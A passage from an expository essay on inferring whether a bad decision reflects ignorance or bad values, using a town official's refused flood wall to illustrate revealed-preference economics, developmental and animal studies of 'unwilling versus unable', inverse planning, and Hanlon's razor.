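Now suppose she picks the better project only 30% of the time. Noise can't explain this, since in the model it only pulls an agent towards 50%. With a competence of 2.2, the model puts $D$ at about −0.39, which would mean she prefers the projects that are worse for the town. But she would choose the same way if she valued the better projects at +0.39 and was mistaken about which they were. For example, the engineers may grade danger from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent, while she thinks 5 is the most urgent. The account choices can't distinguish these explanations, because she would get 90% of them right in either case.

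The town can separate the two explanations by telling the official how the scale works. If she misread it and means well, the rate at which she picks the better project should rise from 30% to 70%. If she prefers the worse projects, it should stay at 30%. An official who prefers the worse projects and has also misread the scale would pick the better project 70% of the time before the correction and 30% after it. A record that gets worse after an honest briefing is therefore strong evidence of bad values, even if it looked good before.

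Behaviour that doesn't change after people are given information is weaker evidence, because people often ignore what others tell them. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) discusses American workers whose employers would add to whatever they saved for retirement. A two-page survey explained this benefit to workers who weren't saving, including some who were old enough to withdraw the money without penalty and so were turning down free money. The survey did not lead them to enrol, but that doesn't show that they didn't want the money.

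Suppose a briefing changes the choices of three fools in ten and one knave in twenty. If the official changes her choices, the likelihood ratio is six to one in favour of her being a fool. If she doesn't, it is only about 1.4 to one in favour of her being a knave. The town can improve the test by making the briefing clearer and checking that she understood it, because more fools will then change their choices. It should also keep praise and blame out of the briefing, or a knave may change her choices to please the people watching.

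### Using mistakes to find preferences

Economists long avoided the problem by assuming that people choose what is best for them. Using the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, they look for a utility function that ranks a person's purchases as the best she could afford. Beshears and colleagues explain that economists usually then assume these preferences represent the person's true interests. That seems reasonable when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but less so when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, since workers in surveys rate such shares, on average, as safer than a diversified fund.

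Even the strict theory requires assumptions that no choice could confirm. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, imagine a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happiest if somebody imposed death on her, because her utility may depend on which options she had as well as on what she got. Asking her to choose between having a choice and not having one wouldn't help, since that would itself be a choice. The same could be true in the official's less absurd case. She may refuse every wall for fear of looking extravagant, and be delighted when the capital builds one without asking her.

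Since economists can't avoid such assumptions, Kőszegi and Rabin propose replacing the assumption that people never err with weaker ones that let an observer infer both mistakes and preferences. The observer first finds a setting where some preference is obvious, usually for more money over less, and uses people's bets to infer their beliefs. The observer then compares those beliefs with the true odds. If they differ, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret other choices, where the preferences are not obvious.

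In their main example, a woman bets on a fair coin. Before any flips, she bets as though heads and tails were equally likely. After six heads in a row she bets as though the chance of tails were 55%, and after six tails as though it were 45%. She seems to believe in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that an outcome is "due" if it hasn't come up for a while. Now suppose she can choose which outcome of the next flip wins her blueberries and which wins her huckleberries. After six heads she assigns blueberries to tails, and after six tails she assigns them to heads. Someone who thought she enjoyed betting on change could infer nothing from this about her tastes in fruit. Someone who knew she believed the fallacy could infer that she prefers blueberries, because she keeps assigning them to the outcome she thinks is more likely.

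The official's errors could be useful in the same way. If many small decisions show that she counts only one year's benefit from anything that lasts for decades, the town can correct for this when it considers the wall. Her refusal is then weak evidence of how much she cares. If she approved a clinic even though one year's benefit hardly seemed to justify it, her approval is strong evidence that she cares about the people who will use it.

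Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that a determined opponent can always describe apparently mistaken behaviour as rational, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also implies. But when a gambler bets that a streak will end, they prefer to explain it by the gambler's fallacy rather than by a taste for betting on change. The fallacy predicts in advance what she will do with dice, lotteries and fruit, whereas the rival theory has to add a new taste each time. This doesn't rule out the mirror pair, in which she wants to lose money and is bad at losing it, so the observer still has to assume from the start that people want money.

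### Choices made in bad conditions

An observer can sometimes identify a mistake from the circumstances without a theory of how the agent went wrong. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Many are injured and some die. Nobody infers that they want to be run over, because they clearly weren't paying attention to the traffic, and they behave differently when they pay attention.

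Bernheim and Rangel divide each choice into a set of options and an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what a person chooses but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on their behalf. An example is the order in which a form lists the options. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses one option over another if they never pick the second when the first is available, whatever the condition. This rule gives no answer when the person's choices conflict across conditions. An observer can then set aside any condition in which there is independent evidence that the person failed to take in the available information. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in one of these suspect conditions and is contradicted by the person's choices in other conditions.

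Someone may choose one option after hearing both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark or that the person is blind, we should follow the first choice. A quiz can also show that someone ignored critical information. Suppose the official rejects the wall when she sees its price beside one year's expected damage, but accepts it when she sees the damage expected over the wall's whole life. If a quiz shows that she mistook the yearly figure for the total, her second decision is a better guide to what she wants.

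Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to people's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited experience, marketing by others, and choices that trade off the present against the future. The evidence on passive choice is especially clear. At four companies that changed the default in their retirement plans, 25% to 43% of employees had joined within six months when they had to sign up, and 86% to 96% were in the plan when the company enrolled them unless they objected. If many of these employees had held a strong preference either way, the default would have mattered less. By the same reasoning, an official who lets last year's budget roll over without adding a wall reveals much less about her preferences than one who removes a wall from the budget.

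Choices made under a default can still be evidence of what people want. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that plausible assumptions of varying strength can recover people's preferences exactly or within limits. Suppose 40% of a firm's workers join a savings plan when they have to sign up, and 90% stay in when they are enrolled unless they object. If a default only ever draws people towards itself, and anyone who departs from it gets what they want, at least 40% want to save and at least 10% don't, so the true share who want to save is between 40% and 90%. If workers who go along with the default want to save in the same proportion as those who resist it, the share is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The 80% estimate depends on this last assumption, and people who never fill in forms may well differ from people who do.

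Experience can also reveal which choices were mistakes. Beshears and colleagues report that people with new credit cards pay four times as much in fees as they do after several years. Each time they pay a fee, such as one for late payment, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. If they had thought the convenience of settling late was worth the fee, they would have had no reason to cut back. *A Simple Experienced Choice Model* (2026) builds a theory on this idea. It assumes that people make mistakes because their thinking is limited, but stop making them once they have tried the options. It then uses their observable choices to infer which preferences matter for their welfare. The official has little chance to learn about her wall in this way, because a flood may come once a decade and she may have left her job by then.

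#### When two choices conflict

Finding that someone has made a mistake doesn't always show which choice it was. Suppose that building the wall costs the official 4 in trouble this year and brings her 6 in satisfaction the year after. Like many people, she gives anything that isn't immediate half its full weight. When she considers in advance whether to build it next year, both figures count for half:

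$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 1$$

She promises the wall. When next year comes, the trouble is immediate and only the satisfaction counts for half:

$$-4 + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = -1$$

She refuses. She has made no mistake of fact or arithmetic, and the same thing will happen every year. Beshears and colleagues, who use these figures for an ordinary investment, conclude that her choices can't show which of the two preferences represents her interests.

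Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic, then asks for it during labour. Perhaps she lacks the self-control to carry out her plan, in which case her earlier choice was better. Or perhaps she couldn't appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, and her later choice was better. Both theories explain what she does, but they imply opposite things about what would be good for her.

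Some evidence supports the second kind of explanation for other strong feelings. In an experiment that Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) cite, long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. Even people with years of experience seem to underestimate a craving when they aren't feeling it. This shows that a calm judgement can be ill-informed, but it doesn't settle whether giving in to the craving is in an addict's interests.

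Asking the official which of her two choices she endorses only adds a third choice. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any such choice between choices must also happen in advance, so we can't use it as an impartial test of whether advance choices deserve more respect. Counting the conditions that lead to each choice doesn't help either, because an agent may choose badly in most conditions and well in the rare one where somebody has explained the options properly.

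### What pharmacists buy

Perhaps the best way to learn how an agent would choose without its mistakes is to watch somebody with the same aims who doesn't make those mistakes. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) did this for headache pills. In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose, for $1.99. The purchase alone doesn't show whether people who buy Bayer get something they value, such as reliability or comfort, or wrongly think that the pills work better.

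The study's model compares the price difference, $\Delta p$, with how much more a shopper thinks the brand is worth, $\Delta v$, and how much more it is really worth to the shopper, $\Delta \tilde{v}$. The shopper buys the brand when $\Delta v$ is at least $\Delta p$. This is a mistake if

$$\Delta v \geq \Delta p > \Delta \tilde{v}$$

and it costs the shopper $\Delta p - \Delta \tilde{v}$. Someone who pays $4.30 extra for pills that are really worth $1 more to her loses $3.30. The observer can see $\Delta p$ but neither of the other two, so Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that experts know the true value and that it is the same for everyone else.

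"Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?" uses records of more than 77 million shopping trips by 125,114 American households between 2004 and 2011. Household members scanned the barcodes of what they bought, and many answered surveys about their jobs and what they knew about the products. On average, people correctly named the active ingredient of a branded headache remedy 59% of the time, compared with 89% for pharmacists. National brands made up 26% of the average household's headache pills, but about 9% in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping.

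Pharmacists differ from other shoppers in more than knowledge, so the researchers compared people who used the same chain in the same area and quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics. A gap of 15 percentage points remained between households where a pharmacist or doctor did the shopping and otherwise similar ones. The gap was also sizeable among people who no longer had a job, which suggests that free samples at work don't fully explain it. Among shoppers who could name every ingredient and believed that store brands were just as safe, occupation made little difference, as we would expect if pharmacists buy differently because of what they know.

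Suppose, as a rough approximation, that with a pharmacist's knowledge the average household would also buy brands for 9% of its pills. Then 17 of every 26 branded pills it buys now, or about two-thirds, are mistakes. The household buys the other nine because it prefers the brand or because the cheaper version is out of stock. An observer who sees a stranger buy Bayer should therefore think the stranger is more likely to be misinformed than to value the brand. If the stranger turns out to be a pharmacist, misinformation becomes a much less plausible explanation.

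By the same test, most people who buy branded food are not making a mistake. Professional chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average shopper, which suggests that some people overpay for these staples. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, however, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by an average of only 2%. In 93 of these categories, chefs were more likely than other shoppers to buy the national brand. If people who know food well pay extra for brands, other shoppers who do so may also be getting what they want.

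These results also bear on whether skill carries over between tasks, which the town has to assume if it judges the official's competence by their savings accounts. Neither knowing the ingredients of headache pills nor working in health care predicted which salt and sugar people bought. Chefs did buy more store-brand headache pills, so some skill may transfer. But the town would be wise to test the official's competence with choices as close as possible to decisions about flood walls.

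Placebo effects are a problem for the method because beliefs may change what a product is worth. If believing in Bayer makes the pills work better, a shopper who learns that they are ordinary aspirin loses some of that benefit, and the pharmacist's choice is no longer right for her. This problem doesn't arise with an engineer's opinion of a flood wall, because the official's beliefs don't affect whether the river rises.

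To judge the official against experts, the town would need people who understand rivers and care about the town as much as she does, but it can't identify them without knowing how much she cares. It could instead compare officials in many towns. If those who trained as engineers usually build walls, and others with similar careers and ambitions usually don't, ignorance probably explains most refusals. That would raise the odds that she is a fool, although she might still be one of the few who know the risk and don't mind it.

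### Is there a rational agent inside?

All these methods try to reconstruct what someone would choose without some defect of knowledge, attention or self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no such choice. They think economists have come to treat a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true wishes we could read if we could see through the shell.

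In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12. Others, who could choose either a mug or money, valued the mug at only $3.12. Everyone faced the same options, a mug or a sum of money to take home. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The students may have had no real price in mind.

Even a perfect reasoner might not settle on one price. Infante and colleagues argue this with an example about a man called Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also unlimited knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he breaks no principle of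 reasoning by taking whichever is in front. His choices may then depend on the display as much as Joe's do, so removing Joe's defects wouldn't reveal a hidden preference.

Infante and colleagues concede that some cases are clear. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who picks an expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. The official who compared the cost of the wall with a single year's damage also made a mistake, because she got a sum wrong. An official who can't decide how to weigh the budget against the lower streets is more like Joe. If she favours the wall after visiting the streets and opposes it after meeting the treasurer, the town may be wrong to think that one of these moods hides her true values.

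The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a version of purification. If Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman argued, we can conclude that health matters more to him than sweets without imagining an inner rational agent. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues describe a Joe who also thinks that life has room for small pleasures. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. To conclude that his regret at the mirror shows what he really prefers, we would need an account of correct reasoning that favours that judgment, and they say that economists haven't provided one.

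*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only structural rationality, so we don't have to assume there is a perfect reasoner inside Joe. This answers the objection that purification relies on bad psychology. But a student who consistently valued the mug at $3.12 and one who consistently valued it at $7.12 would both have coherent attitudes, so we can't choose between the prices on coherence alone.

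Bernheim avoids the inner agent by defining welfare in terms of choice, without asking what objectives lie behind it. The town could use this approach to work out which of the official's decisions to respect without inferring her true values. That may be enough for an economist who has to recommend a policy, but not for a town that wants to know whether to trust her, because calling someone a knave or a fool is a claim about her objectives. Thoma (2020), discussing a later book by Sugden, calls his critique of purification powerful and asks how welfare economists can still respect people's judgement if they choose differently in different contexts.

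One source of evidence is whether people regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes. Savage once broke his own axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 tickets. Within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took, and the other 11 offered the same choice in both pairs. He decided that the axioms were right and his first answers were wrong, though he still found those answers attractive.

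Nielsen and Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), tested whether people would revise choices that broke axioms they had endorsed. Participants first reported which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with a payment that depended on their answers. They then chose between lotteries, and when their choices broke one of these axioms, the researchers let them reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. They were applying their own standard rather than an economist's, so their original choices did not merely reflect unusual preferences. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were also correlated with response times and measures of cognition.

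The town could try this with the official by asking her whether a project that prevents more damage for less money should come first and, if she agrees, showing her two decisions that broke the rule. She may find a slip in her arithmetic and change the second decision, as a fool would. She may drop the rule and explain that the damage in one case fell on people who don't vote. Or she may endorse the rule in the morning and an exception to it in the afternoon, in which case Infante and colleagues' doubt about settled values would apply to her.

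## How do people judge, and how reliable are they?

People rarely run such tests on each other. Those who hear that the official has turned down a flood wall form an opinion of her within minutes, based on that one act and what they already think of officials. Psychologists have studied how people, including infants too young to talk, form such opinions.

### Unwilling or unable

The psychologist Tanya Behne and her colleagues had an adult offer toys to infants and sometimes fail to hand one over. In some trials the adult was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself. In others she was unable, and clumsily dropped the toy while trying to pass it. *Unwilling or unable* (Völter, Lonardo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, from the age of nine months, infants reached for the toy and looked away from the adult more often when she was unwilling. The paper treats both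 reactions as signs of impatience.

*'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* (Call, Hare and colleagues, 2004) describes a similar experiment with chimpanzees. An experimenter repeatedly passed them food through a hole in a clear panel, but on some trials didn't. Tomasello, who helped devise the design, explains it in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022). The unwilling experimenter stared at the food, ate it or teased the ape with it. Each of these acts was matched with two in which the experimenter made similar movements but was unable to pass the food. For teasing, the experimenter either dropped the food so that it rolled back or tried to force it through a hole that was too small. The chimpanzees did more to get the food and left the testing station sooner when the experimenter was unwilling than when the experimenter was unable.

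Tomasello writes that the chimpanzees reacted with frustration or impatience to all the unwilling acts and patiently to all the unable ones. Völter and colleagues report more mixed results for the 12 animals. The chimpanzees begged and protested more at teasing than at a blocked hole, but not significantly more than at clumsiness. They left sooner after teasing than after clumsiness, but not significantly sooner than after a blocked hole. With so few animals, the experiment may simply have been too small to detect the other expected differences.

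Völter and colleagues ran a larger test on 96 pet dogs and registered their predictions in advance. In an earlier study, the experimenter had said "ha-ha!" when teasing and "oops!" when clumsy, and dogs may well have learned at home what usually follows those sounds. This time she stayed silent, wore a mask and kept a neutral expression. In the first of two experiments, each dog had 12 trials of 30 seconds, in which she pulled a piece of sausage back as if unwilling to give it, dropped it on a ramp so that it rolled out of reach, or pushed it against a covered hole. In both experiments the dogs were more impatient with the unwilling experimenter, and computer tracking of their movements confirmed the difference. But when the dogs could later choose between experimenters, they showed no measurable preference.

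A dog may wait because someone who keeps trying to feed it will probably succeed soon. The dog would then be predicting whether it will get the sausage, and might not need to form any opinion of the person. The blocked hole makes the behaviour even harder to interpret, because a dog that understood the obstacle would have good reason to walk away even from a well-meaning experimenter.

An experiment with 15 Tonkean macaques shows how hard it is to vary only the experimenter's intention. Canteloup and Meunier (2017), in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, found that the monkeys spent about 35% of the time trying to grab a raisin from an experimenter who was teasing them, and 14% when a shutter stopped her from handing it over. The monkeys may have understood that she was unwilling to give them the raisin, or they may have grabbed more because no shutter was in the way. The original article also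 reported more threats towards the unwilling experimenter. Canteloup and Meunier (2019), in *Correction*, removed that finding from their summary after learning of errors in the statistics, but kept the finding about grabbing.

Human infants also seem to need to see an adult act before they respond differently to unwillingness and inability. In Legrain's experiments with 13-month-olds, an adult could send a toy rolling down a gutter to the infant. Infants looked away more often and for longer when she was unwilling than when she was unable, but only if she acted on the gutter. If she sat still, they behaved the same way in both cases. A letter refusing to pay for a flood wall is more like the case where the adult sits still, since nobody can see the official try.

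She may also have failed only because she acted on bad information, and to recognise this, the observer must keep track of a false belief. Chimpanzees can keep track of some of what others know. In studies that Tomasello reviews, low-ranking chimpanzees went for food if a dominant rival hadn't seen it being hidden, and avoided it if the rival had. However, great apes have consistently failed tests in which they must act appropriately on another's false belief, and researchers dispute the evidence from studies of where apes look. An ape might therefore be able to excuse someone for being clumsy but not for being misinformed. Children also take time to learn to excuse people who were misinformed. Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, note that adults give more weight to intentions than to outcomes, while young children often do the reverse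 when asked for a verbal judgement.

This evidence doesn't measure how often observers are right about real motives. The experimenter who seems unable to pass the sausage has agreed beforehand not to pass it, so a dog that waits patiently is responding to someone who is pretending convincingly.

### Planning in reverse

A woman walking down a street suddenly stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be behaving erratically, or have changed her mind about where to go, or have just posted a letter and set off on her next errand. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses this example to introduce a theory of how people explain each other's actions. In this theory, an observer has a rough model of how someone with a given goal would plan, and uses it to work backwards from the person's actions to the goal.

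In their model, an agent moves around a maze and pays a small cost for each step until it reaches its goal. It picks each move $a$ with a probability that depends on the move's expected value for its goal $G$:

$$P(a \mid G) \propto e^{\beta Q_G(a)}$$

Here $Q_G(a)$ is minus the total cost the agent expects if it makes move $a$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the best move. This is the noisy rationality of the logit model, with $\beta$ in place of $b$. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer which goals are likely given the moves.

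For example, an observer might watch an agent in a corridor with goal A at the north end and goal B at the south end. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, so an agent that wants A loses 2 by stepping south, 1 for the step and 1 for coming back. If $\beta$ is 1, an agent that wants A steps north 88% of the time, and an agent that wants B steps north 12% of the time. One step north therefore multiplies the observer's odds that the agent wants A by about 7.4. If the observer expects more mistakes and sets $\beta$ at 0.25, the same step multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the observer learns less from each step.

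Suppose the agent takes four steps north, then turns round and walks all the way to B. If it wanted B throughout, it made four blunders, which has a probability of about 0.0002. If it first wanted A, the four steps have a probability of 0.6. Even if the observer allows only a one in twenty chance that the agent then changed its mind, this explanation is about 150 times better. But an observer who assumes that goals never change must attribute the detour to incompetence. The same walk can therefore look like a mistake or like a different aim, depending on which goals the observer considers possible.

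Baker and colleagues showed people animations of agents moving through mazes to find out which assumptions people make. In three experiments, people judged an agent's goal as it moved, judged its earlier goal in hindsight, or predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared these answers with versions of the model in which goals could change or include stops along the way. They concluded that people's inferences were approximately rational and that people were flexible about the kinds of goals they considered.

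The agents in these mazes could see everything, so the model did not allow for misinformed agents. Baker and colleagues sketched a more general version in which beliefs depend on what an agent has been able to see, but didn't test it in these experiments. Someone who applied the maze model to the official would assume that she knew the true odds of a flood, and would attribute her refusal to sloppiness or to her aims.

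### Costs, rewards and blame

*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people, from early childhood, expect others to choose the plan with the highest utility, which is its expected reward minus its expected cost. If every plan's expected cost exceeds its expected reward, they expect the agent to do nothing. An observer who knows the cost of an act can then infer something about its reward.

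Five-year-olds can infer an agent's preferences and abilities from its choices. In one experiment, they watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had picked each snack once, but the children said that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers much more than cookies and a second liked both equally. With the cookies on a low box and the crackers on a high one, both puppets took cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

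Younger children also understand that ignorance leads to regret. Four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan, a tropical fruit, over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children worked out that this was the one that had never seen the fruits before. By the same reasoning, an official who is appalled by the flood probably didn't expect it.

*Not So Innocent*, an earlier paper, tested whether an agent's competence affects moral judgements. In the experiment, also described in a later summary by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, two-year-olds watched two puppets make a toy play music. One succeeded on the first try, and the other needed several attempts. The children preferred to play with the competent puppet and judged it nicer. Then a parent asked for help with the toy, and both puppets refused. The children still wanted to play with the competent puppet, but now judged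 the clumsy one nicer.

The difference in effort explains the change. If helping takes the competent puppet 1 unit of effort and the clumsy one 5, each refusal shows only that the puppet valued helping less than the effort it required. The competent puppet must value helping at less than 1, while the clumsy one might value it at anything up to 5. The town could reason the same way about two officials who each refuse to fund a wall, one with a full treasury and one with hardly enough money for the school. The refusal from the official with the full treasury is stronger evidence of indifference.

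Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that more than one combination of costs and rewards can usually explain the same behaviour. Someone who climbs a hill may put up with the climb for the view, or may enjoy the climb and not care about the view. They suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. This default is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it is useful because it counts against the official's mirror image, who works hard for results that she hates.

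The calculus describes how people think others choose, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that this can differ from how people actually choose. They compare it to intuitive physics, which is wrong about much of the universe but good enough for catching a ball. The calculus can be badly wrong where people have systematic biases. For instance, an observer who doesn't know how strongly defaults affect people will conclude that workers who never sign up for a retirement plan hardly want the money.

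### Do people expect the worst?

Several lines of research suggest that adults are also too quick to see bad motives (reviewed in Ballantyne and Ditto's *Hanlon's Razor*, 2021). In 2005, the psychologist Glenn Reeder and colleagues found that people in moral and political disagreements tended to attribute self-interest and other bad motives to their opponents. Those most involved in an issue did this most, suspecting hidden motives and even doubting that their opponents knew their own motives.

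In 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges found a related pattern in how people judge groups. People tended to think that their own group was motivated more by love for one another than by hatred of its rivals, and that the other group was motivated more by hatred than by love. If both sides in a conflict think this, at least one of them is wrong, but the pattern doesn't show which, since one group may really be acting mostly out of hatred.

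In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) asked participants to read short stories in which a character had several options, predict which one the character would take, and rate how good or bad the motives were. In the first experiment, the 323 participants tended to expect the character to act on the worst motive. They also expected the character to do something worse than they would choose themselves.

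Walmsley and O'Madagain tried to replicate both findings in a preregistered second experiment with 967 people and a wider range of stories. People again expected characters to act on their worst motive in the original stories, but not in the new ones, so this expectation may depend on the story rather than hold generally. The difference between self and other did replicate. A small conference poster, also called *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* (2023), similarly reported that 53 schoolgirls rated themselves as morally superior to the characters in every scenario.

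The first finding alone couldn't prove that anybody had made a mistake, because fictional characters have no real motives to misjudge. The comparison with oneself is more revealing. If the characters are ordinary people, participants as a group shouldn't expect them to behave worse than they themselves would. But participants may be judging the characters fairly and overestimating how well they would behave themselves. Likewise, the town's residents may be right that the official put her career first, and wrong only in thinking that they would have done otherwise.

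Psychologists may also be too ready to think badly of people. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the structure of social psychology leads to a persistently gloomy view of human nature, emphasizing obedience, cruelty, conformity and bias. A field that rewards discoveries of bias will tend to publish them, so a finding that held up only for its original stories deserves some caution.

Some apparent cynicism may come from a failure of imagination. Ballantyne and Ditto describe a "method blind spot", in which an observer doesn't know how an opponent reached a conclusion and so can't see where the opponent went wrong. People also often assume that others know what they know. A neighbour who has lived beside the river for forty years may assume that everyone knows how often it floods.

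This affects the likelihood ratio. In the first calculation about the official, a fool would decline the wall six times in ten. The neighbour by the river can't imagine a well-meaning person declining it, and puts that chance at one in ten. This raises the ratio from 1.5 to 9, and the probability of knavery from 27% to 69%. The starting odds are the same, so the difference comes from overlooking most of the ways in which a decent official might get the decision wrong, and not from a low opinion of officials in general.

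As a remedy, Ballantyne and Ditto recommend asking opponents how they formed their views. They cite research in which people respected an opponent's moral beliefs more when the opponent described personal experiences instead of giving facts. This may be because the experiences show where the beliefs came from. If the official explained that she had spent her career in a dry district and had seen three towns bankrupt themselves on useless walls, the neighbour could at least see how someone might honestly underestimate the danger from the river.

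### Is Hanlon's razor good advice?

Hanlon's razor, the maxim about malice and stupidity, probably takes its name from Robert J. Hanlon, who submitted it to a book of jokes about Murphy's law in 1980. Ballantyne and Ditto knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined it directly.

They first make Hanlon's razor more precise. "Stupidity" covers any epistemic defect, including missing information, a lapse of attention and flawless reasoning from misleading evidence. "Malice" covers any moral defect, including undue self-interest and lack of compassion, with or without a wish to harm. These are close to the fool and the knave. The razor applies only where both explanations are plausible. This excludes a wrong answer in arithmetic, which is not plausibly a moral defect, and seeing nothing wrong with torturing people for pleasure, which is not plausibly just an epistemic one.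 In the cases between, under the more precise version, we should never blame a moral defect when an epistemic one adequately explains the behaviour.

How we apply Hanlon's razor depends on what counts as an "adequate" explanation. If an explanation only had to be possible, we could never infer bad values, because some planner would produce any behaviour from good values. Even a plausible explanation can be the less likely of the two. Suppose one fool in three would do what the official did, but every knave would. Folly explains her act quite well, yet the act still triples the odds that she is a knave. Someone applying the razor checks how well folly explains an act, but not how much better knavery explains it.

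#### The argument from accuracy

One defence of the razor is that it corrects a bias. If people see malice too often, looking for stupidity first should bring them closer to the truth. Ballantyne and Ditto accept, at least for the sake of argument, that people in conflicts are too moralistic, but they doubt that this is enough to justify the razor in general.

The rule would improve accuracy in general only if errors came mostly from stupidity, and Ballantyne and Ditto give several reasons to doubt that they do. When two people disagree, each usually thinks the other is mistaken, but one of them may have made no mistake. The official may have been right that the money did more good on the roads, in which case both of the razor's explanations are wrong. Some people do err from malice, as the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot did. Others err from both malice and stupidity. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest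 the US president Richard Nixon as an example, whose order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist was plausibly both wicked and stupid.

Whether the razor helps therefore depends on how many knaves there are. A suspicious observer might recognise every knave but also condemn half of all fools, while a strict follower of the razor might always find an adequate innocent explanation and condemn nobody. If 20 of 100 officials are knaves and the rest fools, the suspicious observer wrongly condemns 40 fools and the follower of the razor misses 20 knaves, so the razor halves the number of mistakes. If 50 are knaves, the suspicious observer makes 25 mistakes and the follower of the razor makes 50. At these error rates, the razor improves accuracy only if fewer than a third of the officials are knaves.

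In practice the razor may change people's judgements less than this. Ballantyne and Ditto note that warning people about a bias often doesn't remove it, and that trying to correct a bias can backfire. Nobody has shown how often remembering the razor improves people's judgements.

#### The argument from charity

Another defence is that the razor helps people get along even when it doesn't make them more accurate. When two groups disagree about a policy, each may think the other wants the same things but disagrees about how to get them, or that the other wants something bad. People who think the other side wants something bad tend to be less cooperative and less tolerant. If they apply the razor and consider that the other side may be misinformed, they could become more willing to share evidence and listen to the reply.

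The razor differs from the philosophers' principle of charity because it assumes good motives but poor reasoning. It may not feel charitable to the person being judged. A scientist who values intelligence above character, for example, might rather be called wicked than stupid. Ballantyne and Ditto also suspect that the razor appeals partly because it flatters its users, who get to feel both cleverer than their opponents and generous towards them.

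Anger is another obstacle. People who feel that an opponent is evil may also feel that it would be wrong to withhold that judgement, so the razor may fail in the conflicts where it would help most. Even people who attribute an opponent's behaviour to ignorance or error may then treat the ignorance or error as a moral failing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some people denied that medical masks gave any protection against the virus. An observer could easily call them misinformed, but might also think the error so serious and so easy to correct that only a bad person would persist in it. Similarly, a resident might accept that the official had seen only a few years of river records, but blame her for not asking for more.

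Considering both explanations can do harm. Ballantyne and Ditto cite studies by Steven Fein and James Hilton, who define suspicion as actively entertaining rival hypotheses about someone's motives. Suspicious people were less inclined to take others at their word and liked them less. A neighbour who had assumed that the official meant well might therefore become warier of her after hearing the razor. Charitable observers are also easier to exploit, because a knave has good reason to pose as a fool.

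The razor also directs attention away from its user, because applying it assumes that the other person has made an error and leaves only the kind of error to be decided. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest an additional rule that people should seriously examine their own moral and epistemic competence before attributing any error to someone else. They admit that this narrows the razor's use, because it is hard for people to know that they are competent on controversial questions.

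### Acting before the verdict is in

Condemning a fool and trusting a knave are rarely equally bad, although the count of mistakes among the 100 officials weighted them equally. A town loses a few hours a month if it requires a second signature on a fool's budgets, but it may lose its lower streets if it lets a knave act unchecked.

Let $p$ be the probability that the official is a knave. Suppose that wrongly treating a fool as a knave costs 1, wrongly trusting a knave costs 9, and the right response to either costs nothing. Taking the precaution then has an expected cost of $1-p$, and trusting her has an expected cost of $9p$. The precaution is the better choice when

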